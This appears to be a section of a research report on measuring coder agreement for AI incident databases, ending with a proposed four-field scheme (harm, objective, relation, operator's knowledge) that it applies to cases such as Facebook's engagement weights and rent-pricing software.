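A code is useful only if two people reading the same report would usually choose it. Researchers measure this with percentages, or with coefficients such as Cohen's kappa (κ) and Krippendorff's alpha (α), which correct for lucky agreement. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for what chance would produce. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

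Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare codes. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents. Both label 10 of them side effects, both reject the label for 75, and they split on the other 15, so one uses the label 18 times and the other 17. They agree on 85 percent of incidents, but chance alone would give about 71 percent, so κ is only 0.48. The similar totals would make the coding look reliable, although only 10 incidents received the label from both coders.

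I know of no published test of a code for side effects, but researchers have measured agreement on related codes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers failures of AI programs that write software. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted breakdowns in services that run AI models. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) classifies what people did after an incident, such as apologizing or paying compensation.

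| Source | What coders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Kind of harm | α = 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Kind of failure | α = 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to flag a worst case | κ = 0.58 |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Cause | 65%, against 78% overall |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause, from four categories | κ = 0.89 |
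| *What Comes After Harm?* | Response to the harm | 93% |

The percentages and coefficients are not comparable, but within each of the two sources that report both, coders agreed less about causes than about the harm or their labels overall. By convention, an alpha above 0.8 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat everything that depends on their failure codes as provisional.

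The 0.89 shows that coders can agree on causes, but it comes from only 31 incidents and four concrete categories, such as infrastructure failure and wrong model configuration. Engineers studying production failures probably also had better records than a newspaper provides. Coders applying a side-effect code have neither advantage, because they must judge an omission, a cause and a state of mind together, usually from press reports. Jiao and colleagues' coders had some of their strongest disagreements over the line between improper and malicious use, which depends partly on intent.

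Feeds would be the hardest of the three cases. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and people could reasonably differ on whether anyone had been harmed. Whether a change in someone's politics is a harm is at least as contestable, whereas a rent increase can be measured in money. Paeth and colleagues report that better instructions reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators differ in culture and experience.

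Using a language model instead may not solve this problem. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five security incidents, and their tags had an average overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. ChatGPT's tags had an overlap of about 0.55 with theirs. Current models are far stronger, but they would still be working from reports that don't contain the ranking formula.

### Four fields instead of one code

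A better design would split the judgment into four fields. This is this report's own suggestion, though parts of it have precedents.

| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Harm | What people lost, and who lost it |
| Objective | The quantity the system maximized, or "unknown" |
| Relation | Left out; counted lightly; harm raises the score; score rises but the job fails; system misses its own objective; bug |
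| Operator's knowledge | No evidence; should have checked; staff knew; decision-makers knew; harm wanted (each with a date and a source) |

Li and colleagues already record the harm, the people harmed and the failure separately for 499 incidents, and they let coders choose every failure that applies. Hoffmann and Frase's version for the AI Incident Database records whether someone designed the system to be harmful. The design could borrow the distinction between "known" and "potential" entries from Pittaras and McGregor. Its new parts are the relation between the harm and the objective, and the dated entry for what was known.

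Applied to four cases from the earlier evidence, the fields would look like this:

| Case | Harm | Objective | Relation | Operator's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 weights | More divisive posts | Weighted engagement | Left out | Warning in late 2018, staff findings by 2019 |
| Shared rent software | Tenants pay more | Revenue, exact formula unknown | Harm raises the score | Wanted higher revenue; joint pricing in dispute |
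| Discord's bans | Lost accounts | Matching known harmful images | Bug | No evidence before the 2026 disclosure |
| Deleted war-crimes footage | Lost evidence | Removing posts that break rules | Left out | Public by 2020 |

An analyst using the 2016 definition would select harms coded "left out" and keep only those from before the operator knew. This would include the first months of Facebook's new weights and the early deletions of footage. An analyst who treats side effects as externalities would also select "left out" but ignore the knowledge field, and so would include both cases in full. Neither would include the rents or the bans. The two analysts could use the same data despite disagreeing about what a side effect is, which they couldn't do if each harm had only a single code.

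Splitting the judgment into four fields also shows where coders disagree. If they agreed on each field 85 percent of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would match on all four for only about 52 percent of incidents. A single code contains the same disagreements but hides them. If coders couldn't agree about knowledge, an analyst could still use the other three fields.

The field recording what a company knew would often be empty. Sidhu and colleagues explain that records of design changes, risk assumptions and approvals would help investigators see whether a company's choices contributed to an incident, but companies hold those records. Most of what outsiders know about Facebook and RealPage came from leaks, lawsuits and reporters, so companies that nobody has sued would look more innocent than they are. Coders would have to take "no evidence" to mean only that none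 had been found.

Testing whether the design works would take little effort. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on a random 150 of their incidents before their coders discussed any differences. Two people could do the same here for each field. If agreement on the relation field was well below 0.67, a database could keep the harm and objective fields, which are closer to plain facts, and leave readers to judge whether the harm is a "side effect".
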